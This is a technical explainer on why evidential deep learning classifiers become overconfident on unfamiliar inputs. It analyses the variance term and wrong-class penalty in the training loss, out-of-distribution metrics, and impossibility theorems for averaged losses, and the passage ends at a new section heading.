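# Why evidential classifiers become overconfident: the variance term, the penalty on wrong-class evidence, and the failure to detect unfamiliar inputs

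## How an evidential classifier expresses doubt

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a neural network classifier to output, along with each prediction, a measure of how much evidence supports it. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class, while an evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class. A small total should flag an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source the training data did not cover, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Much of its appeal is that it takes little computation. EDL needs a single pass per input, while the main alternatives generally run a network several times or add parameters to it, as Gao, Chen and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential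 Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024).

Evidential classifiers still tend to report evidence for inputs unlike anything in their training data. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) attribute this to two parts of the usual training objective: a term that rewards a narrow predicted distribution, and a penalty that pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. These work differently, and distinguishing them requires knowing what the network outputs and what the objective trains it to do.

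### What a softmax output leaves out

A network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw scores, called logits, here $f_1,\dots,f_K$. An ordinary classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(f_j)}.$$

These probabilities sum to 1 for any input, so a classifier of handwritten digits assigns digit probabilities even to a photograph of a cat. Even a uniform output, $1/K$ for every class, is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the input is a scrawl that could be any digit or that it contains no digit at all.

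Only the differences between logits affect the result of softmax, so it also discards their overall level, which might have helped. Chen and colleagues give the example of logits $(5, 3, 2)$ and $(0, -2, -3)$. Both yield probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, although each logit in the first set is five higher.

Sensoy and colleagues show the practical consequence by rotating a handwritten 1 step by step. Their softmax network labels it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, and assigns high probability to these wrong answers.

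In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a very mild condition, scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network's top softmax probability tend to 1. These networks are built from units that output $\max(0,t)$, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are affine functions of the input (linear plus a constant). As the input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits change at constant rates that differ between classes, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit. Refusing to answer when the top probability is low therefore doesn't catch these inputs. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it needs an unbounded input space and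 pixel values are bounded. But it does show that softmax confidence doesn't, in general, fall with distance from the training data.

### From logits to uncertainty mass

EDL keeps the network and replaces the softmax step. A function that never goes below zero turns each logit into evidence. The usual choice today is softplus, which *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) writes as

$$e_k = \log\bigl(1+\exp(f_k)\bigr).$$

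Softplus leaves a large positive logit almost unchanged and maps a large negative one to nearly zero. ReLU, suggested in the 2018 paper, instead maps every negative logit to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues argue that this discards too much information. In their simplified variant of EDL, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) averaged 83.6% with ReLU and 90.1% with softplus.

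One can read the evidence $e_k$ as a count of observations in favour of class $k$, though it need not be a whole number. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, make this reading precise: the evidence plays the part that observed counts would play in a Bayesian update. The update starts from one pseudo-observation per class, so the parameters are

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k = K + \sum_k e_k .$$

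The $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. Its density at a probability vector $p$ is

$$D(p\mid\alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{k} p_k^{\alpha_k-1},$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is a normalising constant. With three classes, every possible probability vector is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for complete certainty in one class, and the Dirichlet distribution spreads its weight over that triangle. Without any evidence all the parameters equal 1 and the weight is uniform. As evidence accumulates, the weight gathers around one point. The sum $S$, the total strength, governs how tightly it gathers.

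Two numbers summarise the distribution. Its mean is the projected probability, which serves as the predicted class probability:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}.$$

The uncertainty mass, also called vacuity, is

$$u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The quantity $u$ equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows, whichever classes the evidence favours. Its name comes from subjective logic, a formalism that divides one unit of belief between the classes and an unassigned remainder. Class $k$ receives $b_k = e_k/S$, and the remainder is $u$. The projected probability $\hat p_k = b_k + u/K$ adds an equal share of the remainder to each class's belief.

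In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, forty units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give parameters $(41, 1, \dots, 1)$, a total strength of 50 and an uncertainty mass of 0.2. The same evidence in a three-class problem would give an uncertainty mass of $3/43$, or about 0.07. Uncertainty mass therefore depends on the prior weight, which is the total of the constants added to the evidence for each class. Standard EDL sets this weight to the number of classes.

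The two sets of logits that had the same softmax probabilities now give different outputs. The uncertainty mass is about 0.23 for $(5, 3, 2)$ and about 0.78 for $(0,-2,-3)$. Their top projected probabilities are still close, at 0.46 and 0.44, so the difference in the logits' overall level shows up mainly in the uncertainty mass.

### Three inputs to a three-class network

A network that classifies images as cats, dogs or horses might receive a clear photograph of a cat, a picture of an animal with strong features of both cat and dog, and a picture of a house number. The logits below are invented, and the other figures follow from the formulas and are rounded.

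| Input | Logits | Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | $S$ | Projected probabilities | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (27, −5, −5) | (27, 0, 0) | (28, 1, 1) | 30 | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.10 |
| Cat or dog | (13.5, 13.5, −5) | (13.5, 13.5, 0) | (14.5, 14.5, 1) | 30 | (0.48, 0.48, 0.03) | 0.10 |
| House number | (0.54, −5, −5) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 |

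The ambiguous animal and the house number have nearly the same top probability, 0.48 and 0.50, so anyone who looked only at that figure would treat them alike or, if anything, trust the house number slightly more. Their uncertainty masses are 0.10 and 0.75, because the network has found plenty of evidence for the ambiguous animal, though it conflicts, and almost none for the house number. The Dirichlet distribution is also more spread out for the house number, where the probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with about 0.09 for the ambiguous animal.

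Gao and colleagues call doubt from missing evidence vacuity and doubt from conflicting evidence dissonance. Uncertainty mass measures only vacuity. The clear cat and the ambiguous animal both score 0.10, which is appropriate for judging whether an input is familiar but useless for judging whether its label is correct.

Uncertainty mass also has some justification outside subjective logic. Liu and colleagues compare it with the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty about those probabilities. When $S$ is large, the mutual information is approximately $(K-1)/2S$, so it shrinks in proportion to $u$.

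The outputs have these meanings only if the network assigns evidence sensibly. Training, rather than the formulas, determines whether a house number receives one unit of evidence or fifty.

### The 2018 training objective

For a training sample with label vector $y$ (1 for the labelled class, 0 elsewhere), Sensoy and colleagues minimise the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D(\alpha)}\bigl[\lVert y-p\rVert^2\bigr] \;+\; \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\tilde\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid 1,\dots,1)\bigr].$$

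The first part of the loss is the expected squared error, which is the average squared distance between the label and probability vectors drawn from the predicted Dirichlet distribution. This term is meant to fit the data by leading the network to collect evidence for the labelled class and remove evidence that causes mistakes. It also contains the variance of the class probabilities, which Sensoy and colleagues wanted to shrink on training samples where more evidence improves the fit.

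*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* uses squared error to fit the data. It also considers a marginal likelihood and an expected cross-entropy (the usual classification loss, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution), but in experiments both produced excessively high belief masses and were less stable. Other papers may use a different loss. *Calibrated and uncertain?*, for example, presents EDL with the expected cross-entropy, so results reported for "EDL" in two papers may come from models trained with different losses.

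The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It compares a modified version of the predicted Dirichlet distribution with the uniform one, which represents total ignorance. The modified parameters are

$$\tilde\alpha = y + (1-y)\odot\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The effect is to reset the labelled class to 1 and leave the other parameters as they are. Target evidence, meaning evidence for the labelled class, therefore drops out of the calculation, and only non-target evidence, the evidence for all other classes, incurs a cost. The name used here for this part is the wrong-class penalty.

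Sensoy and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain the purpose of the penalty on wrong-class evidence. A network may learn that a large loop is evidence for a zero, but some sixes have the same loop, and for those images it is misleading evidence. If the training set contains few such sixes, weakening the response to loops would increase the error on the zeros more than it reduced the error on the sixes, so minimizing the expected squared error alone may not remove the misleading evidence. They were not very concerned about this as long as the network still classified the image correctly. They added the penalty because they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for a sample the network could not classify correctly.

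The weight $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$ phases in the penalty, where $t$ is the index of the current epoch (one full pass through the training data). The penalty reaches full strength at epoch ten. Early in training, a network misclassifies many samples that it will later get right, and a full penalty from the start could push their evidence toward zero before the network learns from them.

Neither part of the loss covers unfamiliar inputs, because every sample in the sum has a label from one of the $K$ classes. If the network assigns little evidence to any class when shown a house number, that behavior has to carry over from what it learned on cats, dogs and horses.

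### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To detect OOD inputs with a trained classifier, one picks a score that should be higher for familiar inputs and treats inputs that score above a threshold as familiar. For EDL, the natural score is the negative of the uncertainty mass. Another option is the top projected probability, which is also available for ordinary classifiers.

In their own OOD tests, Sensoy and colleagues instead used the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, so that they could compare EDL with methods that have no uncertainty mass. This entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. They trained one network on handwritten digits and showed it letters, and trained another on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and showed it the other five. They plotted the distribution of entropies on the unfamiliar images, and EDL's entropies were closer to the maximum than those of the rival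 methods.

Later work mostly reports how well a score separates a familiar test set from an unfamiliar one. A stricter threshold on the score accepts fewer unfamiliar inputs but rejects more familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) also reports the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold achieves.

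The two most common summaries don't require choosing a threshold. Each is the area under a curve traced by varying the threshold over all possible values.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. AUROC is 50% for a random score and 100% for a perfect one.

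**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. With familiar inputs as the positive class, recall is the share of familiar inputs that are accepted, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. A perfect score gets an AUPR of 100%. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) notes that a random score gets an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test, so interpreting an AUPR figure requires knowing which class is positive and how common it is.

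Changing the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs changes the precision at a given threshold, even when the classifier and its AUROC stay the same. Suppose the threshold accepts 90% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 of each, 900 of the 1,100 accepted inputs are familiar, so precision is 82%. If there are 5,000 unfamiliar inputs instead, 900 of the 1,900 accepted inputs are familiar, and precision drops to 47%.

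This matters for reading the EDL literature, where the main reported result is usually AUPR with familiar inputs as positives. Chen and colleagues trained standard EDL on CIFAR-10 and tested it against several unfamiliar datasets, with uncertainty mass as the score. It reached an AUPR of 89.3 and an AUROC of 72.6 against photographs of faces, and an AUPR of 70.5 and an AUROC of 84.8 against photographs of places. The faces look much easier to detect than the places by AUPR, but much harder by AUROC. The places set has 36,000 images against 10,000 familiar ones, so a random score would get an AUPR of about 22. The test used only part of a face collection that has a little over 13,000 images in total, so the random baseline there is at least 43. AUPR is therefore suitable for comparing two methods on the same pair of datasets, but not for comparing one method's results across datasets.

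In the same experiments, the AUPR of standard EDL differed by no more than 0.02 points between uncertainty mass and top projected probability on all six unfamiliar datasets, even though the two scores can diverge sharply in principle. This is probably because they rank every input identically when all the evidence falls on one class, since the top probability is then exactly $1 - u(K-1)/K$. The rankings can differ only when several classes receive evidence. In a much harder test with ten classes and one training image per class, the two scores gave different results, with an AUPR of 59.2 for the top probability and 67.8 for uncertainty mass.

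### Absolute and relative overconfidence

In papers, "overconfident on unfamiliar inputs" can mean two things. Absolute overconfidence means that the classifier assigns too much evidence to an unfamiliar input. For example, it gives a house number an uncertainty mass of 0.05 when the value should be near 1. Relative overconfidence is a ranking failure in which the classifier assigns unfamiliar inputs at least as much evidence as familiar ones.

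A classifier can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and still separate them well from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a softmax classifier of handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise the average top probability was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored higher. With uniform noise the average top probability was 83% and the AUROC was 99%.

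A change in training can also make a classifier better in one of the two senses and worse in the other. When Chen and colleagues trained EDL on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar inputs received an average of 29 units of evidence with the wrong-class penalty and 471 without it. With ten classes, those amounts correspond to uncertainty masses of about 0.26 and 0.02. Yet average AUPR was 82.3 with the penalty and 84.5 without it, so the model trained without the penalty ranked inputs slightly better, even though it was far more overconfident in the absolute sense.

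AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot detect absolute overconfidence. The order is enough for an engineer who has samples of the unfamiliar inputs they expect and can set a threshold that separates them from familiar ones. But someone who interprets an uncertainty mass of 0.02 literally, or fixes a cut-off of 0.5 in advance, also needs the absolute values to be right.

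## The variance term and the reward for certainty

The amount of evidence a network outputs depends on its training loss. The expected squared error in the 2018 objective rewards projected probabilities close to the label. Its variance term also rewards a narrow Dirichlet distribution around those probabilities, whether or not the data justify one. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still trains its EDL models with the same expected squared error and a KL penalty.

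### Splitting the expected squared error

Take one training sample with label vector $y$, and let $p$ be a random draw from the predicted Dirichlet distribution. Expanding the square for class $k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_k-p_k)^2\bigr] = y_k^2 - 2y_k\,\mathbb{E}[p_k] + \mathbb{E}[p_k^2].$$

The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so $\mathbb{E}[p_k^2] = \hat p_k^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$. Substituting this and regrouping leaves $(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$. For a Dirichlet distribution the variance of $p_k$ is $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)/(S+1)$, and summing over the classes gives

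$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert y-p\rVert^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2}_{\text{error of the mean}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}}_{\text{variance term}}.$$

The error of the mean measures how far the projected probabilities are from the label, but the variance term doesn't contain the label. It falls when the projected probabilities move towards certainty in one class, or when the total strength $S$ rises while they stay fixed.

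Sensoy and colleagues counted this split among the advantages of squared error and proved three propositions for a sample with one correct label. The variance is smaller than the squared error for every class. Adding evidence for the correct class lowers the error of the mean, and removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most also lowers it. They concluded that the loss shrinks the variance on training samples only when the extra evidence also improves the fit.

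The first proposition compares the sizes of the two terms, but training responds to how each term changes, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a two-class network outputs the parameters $(2,2)$ and then doubles them to $(4,4)$. The projected probabilities remain at one half, so the error of the mean stays at 0.5. The variance term drops from 0.1 to about 0.056, so the loss falls even though the fit is no better. This hardly matters on a single sample, because putting all the new evidence on the correct class would lower the loss much further, but it does matter when similar samples carry different labels.

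### The charge against the variance term

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, argue that the variance term makes overconfidence worse. The variance of a Dirichlet distribution approaches zero only as the distribution contracts to a single probability vector, which would require infinite evidence. The term therefore keeps rewarding more target evidence throughout training. They add that a Dirichlet distribution that has shrunk to a point is just an ordinary probability estimate, so the network would lose the extra layer of uncertainty that was the reason for using EDL. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also observes that averaging the squared error over the distribution implicitly minimises variance.

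*R-EDL* (relaxed EDL) addresses this by dropping the variance term and training only on the error of the mean. Standard EDL computes a squared error for each possible probability vector and then averages the errors, whereas R-EDL averages the vectors first and computes a single squared error from the result.

Chen and colleagues also expect the error of the mean to penalise low evidence less. The labelled class's share of the uncertainty mass counts towards its projected probability, so they think there is less pressure on the network to match the label before it has enough evidence.

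Simple cases have exact formulas, so these claims can be checked by hand. The variance term does reward evidence without limit, as claimed. But on a clearly labelled image, the error of the mean also rewards it without limit, and usually more strongly.

### One clear label

Suppose a network with $K$ classes sees a clear photograph of a cat and reports evidence for "cat" and for nothing else. The parameter for "cat" is then $S-K+1$ and every other parameter is 1. The projected probability of "cat" falls short of 1 by $(K-1)/S$, and each wrong class has a probability of $1/S$. Inserting these into the split gives

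$$\text{error of the mean} = \Bigl(\frac{K-1}{S}\Bigr)^2 + \frac{K-1}{S^2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{S^2},$$

$$\text{variance term} = \frac{(K-1)(2S-K)}{S^2(S+1)}.$$

With ten classes, the two terms take these values:

| Target evidence | $S$ | Projected probability of "cat" | Error of the mean | Variance term | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.082 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
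| 100 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.0074 | 0.0014 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.99 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

Both terms keep falling as evidence grows, and neither reaches zero. The error of the mean behaves this way because EDL adds pseudo-observations to the evidence. Each wrong class keeps a parameter of 1 regardless of training, so the wrong classes' share of the total shrinks only if the total grows. The wrong-class penalty does not prevent this growth, since it ignores target evidence and the non-target evidence is already zero. On this image, the complete 2018 objective has no minimum at any finite amount of evidence, with or without the variance term.

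The uncertainty mass only slightly reduces the demand for evidence. If training compared the label with the belief masses instead of the projected probabilities, the error would be $K^2/S^2$. With ten classes, that is $100/S^2$, compared with $90/S^2$ for the projected probabilities. The tolerance that Chen and colleagues describe therefore reduces the error by ten per cent in this example.

Each term's contribution to the growth of evidence depends on its slope, which is how quickly the term falls as target evidence increases. The slope of the error of the mean is $-2K(K-1)/S^3$. For large $S$, the slope of the variance term is close to $-4(K-1)/S^3$, which is $2/K$ times as steep. With ten classes, the variance term's slope is about 12% of the error's at ten units of evidence and 18% at a hundred, and it approaches 20% from below. With a thousand classes, it is at most 0.2%. With two classes,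 the two slopes become about equal as evidence grows.

In the ten-class case, deleting the variance term removes at most a sixth of the total pull. If training stopped when the slope fell below some fixed level, this would lower the final total strength $S$ by only about 6%, because the slope falls as $1/S^3$. This rough calculation treats each image's evidence as freely adjustable, but it suggests that the variance term is not the main source of large evidence on clearly labelled data.

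The steep fall in the slope also explains why networks produce finite evidence even though the loss has no finite minimum. As evidence rises from ten to a hundred units, the combined slope shrinks from about 0.025 to 0.00016. Evidence keeps growing, but increasingly slowly, and its final value depends on how long training lasts and on whatever else limits the network's outputs.

The slope also depends on the choice of loss. At a hundred units of evidence, it is about 0.0008 with expected cross-entropy, five times the slope with expected squared error. At ten units, it is less than twice as large. This difference may explain the excessively high belief masses that Sensoy and colleagues saw with cross-entropy but did not explain.

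### The effect of the prior weight

The ratio $2/K$ holds for standard EDL, where the prior weight equals the number of classes. For a general prior weight $W$, spread evenly over the classes, the same calculation gives $2/W$. This makes R-EDL harder to assess, because it changes the prior weight as well as removing the variance term. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues add 0.1 rather than 1 to the evidence for each of the ten classes, so the prior weight is 1. There the variance term, if restored, would eventually pull about twice as hard as the error of the mean.

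Even with the variance term in the loss, lowering the prior weight makes the reward for further evidence much smaller than in standard EDL. With a prior weight of 1, ten units of target evidence bring the projected probability to 0.92, which standard EDL reaches only at a hundred units. The combined slope at ten units is about 0.0036, a seventh of the slope in standard EDL. In the R-EDL ablation on CIFAR-10, restoring the variance term lowered average AUPR for unfamiliar inputs by less than one point.

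### Mixed labels

The separate effect of the variance term is clearer when the labels conflict. Suppose a training set contains blurred photographs of small animals, and annotators have labelled half of them "cat" and half "dog". If the network can't tell the two halves apart, it must give them all the same output. With only these two classes, the best projected probabilities are one half each, so both parameters equal $S/2$.

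Whichever label an image carries, the error of the mean is $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 0.5$, regardless of $S$. The variance term is $0.5/(S+1)$, which falls from 0.17 with no evidence to 0.024 at $S=20$ and 0.0045 at $S=110$. All of the reward for further evidence now comes from this term. If nothing opposes it, the evidence for both classes rises together and the Dirichlet distribution concentrates around $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the network becomes certain that each class has probability 0.5.

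The same result holds when the labels are unevenly split. If nine in ten of the blurred images are labelled "cat", the projected probabilities should be 0.9 and 0.1. The parameters $(9,1)$ achieve this with eight units of evidence for "cat" and none for "dog". Until the parameters total 10, the error of the mean also rewards evidence, because a smaller total cannot make the probabilities this unequal. Beyond that total, the network can multiply both parameters by the same factor without changing the probabilities, and only the variance term rewards the added evidence.

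In general, standard EDL can exactly match the label frequencies once $S$ reaches 1 divided by the frequency of the rarest label. A class that never occurs has a frequency of zero, which is why no finite $S$ was enough for the clear photograph of a cat. The criticism in *R-EDL* is therefore strongest for data with ambiguous or noisy labels, where removing the variance term removes all of the reward for evidence beyond a finite amount.

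This example also contradicts the claim that the loss increases evidence only when the fit improves. The projected probabilities already fit as well as they can, yet the loss still falls with every pair of observations the network adds to its evidence.

In full EDL, the wrong-class penalty opposes this growth in evidence, because evidence for "dog" counts as non-target evidence on every image labelled "cat", and vice versa. With a penalty weight of 1, the growth stops almost at once. For even odds between two classes, the total loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence per class, an uncertainty mass of 0.89. With a weight of 0.01, the minimum moves to about 24 units per class, an uncertainty mass of 0.04. *probly* uses both values, with a final weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many more categories. How far the variance term raises evidence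 on ambiguous images therefore depends heavily on the penalty weight, which is unrelated to how ambiguous the images are.

### Why averaging a loss favours a single point

Low uncertainty mass on the blurred images can be justified. If ten thousand of them split evenly between "cat" and "dog", that is strong evidence that the odds are even. But the variance term gives the same reward for low uncertainty when there are only ten images. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) turned this into a general argument that covers other losses and distributions of any shape.

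They begin with the form of the loss. A network outputs a distribution $Q$ over probability vectors, and training scores it by taking an ordinary loss $L_1$ for a single vector and averaging over $Q$:

$$L_2(Q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\bigl[L_1(p,y)\bigr].$$

This scores the network as if it drew its prediction at random from $Q$. Spreading $Q$ is then a poor strategy, because always predicting the mean of $Q$ would give an expected loss at least as low.

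Jensen's inequality makes this precise. For a convex function, the value at an average is never greater than the average of the values. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the predicted probabilities, so

$$L_1(\bar p,y) \le \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\bigl[L_1(p,y)\bigr],$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of $Q$. The left side is the loss for a distribution with all its weight at $\bar p$. Replacing any $Q$ with a point at its own mean therefore never raises the loss.

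For squared error, the averaged loss is exactly the loss at the mean plus the variance term. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that for other sufficiently smooth losses, the averaged loss is approximately the loss at the mean plus a correction that comes from the spread of the Dirichlet distribution.

Expected cross-entropy also rewards a narrow distribution. On the evenly split animals, it falls from 1.00 with no evidence to 0.72 at $S=20$ and 0.70 at $S=110$, approaching 0.69, the cross-entropy of an even prediction. The reward is harder to see than with squared error because the variance doesn't appear as a separate term.

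Bengs and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a coin of unknown bias, a classification problem in which every input is the same. Suppose it lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Bayesian updating from one pseudo-observation per side gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $(8,4)$, under which the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.014, as it should, because the extra tosses make the estimate more certain.

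Minimising the averaged loss instead gives, in both cases, a point at 0.7 with no spread. On the ten tosses, the average squared error is 0.456 for the Bayesian distribution and 0.420 for the point, so training would move away from the Bayesian answer even if it started there. No Dirichlet distribution reaches the minimum, because its parameters would have to be infinite, but the loss keeps falling as the distribution approaches the point.

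Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for a loss of this kind. First, the average uncertainty of the loss-minimising distribution should never rise as the sample grows, and at some stage it should fall. Second, with unlimited data, the distribution should converge to a point at the true probabilities. They prove that no averaged loss satisfies both requirements if $L_1$ obeys Jensen's inequality.

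The proof applies the replacement argument above to the whole sample. No distribution achieves a lower loss than one that puts all its weight on the best possible mean. Since this holds for any sample size, the uncertainty is already zero after the first observation and cannot fall further.

This version of the argument requires a convex loss, but a concave loss makes the overconfidence worse. The best distribution for the coin is then a single point at whichever side came up more often, so the network would be certain that the coin always lands heads despite having seen three tails.

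Bengs and colleagues checked the theorem for squared error in a small simulation. They generated between 10 and 100,000 labels with a true probability of either 0.5 or 0.05, and searched for the best mixture of two Dirichlet distributions, which allows more flexible shapes than a single one. Without any penalty, the best mixture still had an entropy of 0.000 in every setting, compared with 9.967 for a uniform distribution. The results were the same with three classes.

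### Scoring a belief about probabilities

The 2022 theorem covers only one way of building a loss, so a better loss might still exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) investigated whether one does by extending the theory of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. Squared error is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities. For example, someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% can minimize their expected squared error only by reporting 70%.

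The corresponding question for EDL is whether a loss can reward an honest distribution over probabilities when it sees nothing but a class label. If the honest belief is $Q$ and the report is $\hat Q$, the expected score is

$$S_2(\hat Q,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\bigl[L_2(\hat Q,Y)\bigr].$$

A coin example shows why strict properness is impossible here. Suppose Ann is sure a coin is fair, while Ben has no idea of its bias and considers every probability of heads equally likely. Both expect heads half the time, so any report has the same expected score for Ann as for Ben, whatever the loss function. Therefore, no loss function can make "certainly fair" the only best report for Ann and "no idea" the only best report for Ben. In the formula, the belief $Q$ affects the expected score only through its mean, so the width of the belief has no effect.

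The formal theorem goes further and rules out even weak properness for any loss that meets either of two conditions. The first covers nearly continuous losses that are always lower for whichever distribution gives the observed label a higher mean probability. The second covers losses that are sometimes lower for the distribution with the lower mean probability, and that also satisfy a restriction on how the loss differs between classes. A strong pull towards the uniform distribution can produce this reversed ordering. Bengs and colleagues note that a loss could meet neither condition.

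The first half of the theorem appears too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean meets the theorem's condition, yet an honest report achieves the lowest expected loss. Every other distribution with the same mean ties with it, so the loss does not favor one width over another. The same loss remains when R-EDL removes the variance term. The example does not contradict the more important result that no loss of this form makes the honest distribution the unique best answer.

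The 2023 paper's explanation is a missing level of data. One could learn a distribution over probability vectors from a sample of such vectors, but training sets contain class labels, and each input has just one true vector of class probabilities. The paper concludes that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a prior, as in Bayesian statistics, and that the prior will influence how much uncertainty the network reports.

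The impossibility depends on scoring each report against one label at a time. Scoring against two tosses of the same coin together would distinguish Ann from Ben, because she expects the tosses to match half the time and he expects them to match two thirds of the time. Classification data rarely allow this, since each image usually has a single label.

### From a coin to a network

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis from a coin, which has no inputs, to classifiers, which must produce a different distribution for each image. Its theorem for averaged losses assumes a convex loss and a network flexible enough to approximate any assignment of distributions to inputs. If the objective also has no penalty, a network that outputs a single point for every training input minimises the loss.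 The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each training sample and adds up the results.

Their companion theorem on losses computed from the mean is more relevant to R-EDL. Many Dirichlet distributions share the same mean. For example, the parameters $(2,2)$ and $(200,200)$ both give even odds. A loss that depends only on the mean has the same value for both, so the total strength is arbitrary. Removing the variance term ends the reward for certainty on ambiguous inputs, but the remaining loss doesn't reward the right amount of uncertainty.

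This result needs some adjustment for standard EDL, which never lets a Dirichlet parameter fall below 1, whereas Jürgens and colleagues mainly consider networks whose parameters can be any positive numbers. Because of this floor, adding evidence for a clear label always reduces the error of the mean, however much evidence there already is. For mixed labels, the floor sets a minimum total strength, and the strength above that minimum is arbitrary, as in the theorem.

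Testing the theory required a standard for how much uncertainty a network should report. The test used the spread of predictions across ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh training set of the same size. If a hundred such networks disagree widely about an input, the evidential network should report a wide distribution for it. This is a frequentist standard, and others are possible.

The experiment used a single input variable and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9, so the labels were very noisy. The networks had two hidden layers, and the averaged loss was expected cross-entropy. Without a penalty, the evidential networks' 95% intervals were so narrow that the distributions were close to single points, whether the networks were trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 samples. The amount of data should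 have made a visible difference.

They then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 samples for up to 15,000 epochs, changing only the random starting weights. With the averaged loss, the average Dirichlet parameters were still growing at the end of training. With the loss on the mean, these averages varied widely between networks, as one would expect if the data don't determine the total strength. Two people who trained the same model on the same data could therefore report quite different uncertainty masses.

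Practitioners can stop training early, before the distribution collapses. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates uncertainty from the results that users click on, acknowledges that its objective favours a single point. It combines early stopping with a reward for wider distributions and treats the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty. This is reasonable for ranking inputs by uncertainty, but the reported amount of evidence then depends partly on the training schedule.

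OOD detection is a ranking task of this kind. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why EDL performs well at it even though its uncertainty has no reliable numerical meaning. Their own results are about absolute overconfidence.

Both theorems also concern only the inputs on which the loss is computed. The 2022 theorem concerns a coin whose tosses are observed directly, and the 2024 theorem describes a network's outputs at its training points. Suppose two networks output the same enormous evidence on every training image, but on images of house numbers the first outputs none and the second still outputs an enormous amount. Their training losses would be identical, yet the first would separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. The variance term does not favour the second network, so any effect it has on unfamiliar inputs must come from how evidence learned on one set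 of images carries over to another.

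## The penalty on evidence for the wrong classes

The variance term rewards a narrow distribution, whichever class it favours. The wrong-class penalty discourages evidence for every class except the labelled one. Chen and colleagues argue that this penalty removes useful evidence and makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

### Masking the label

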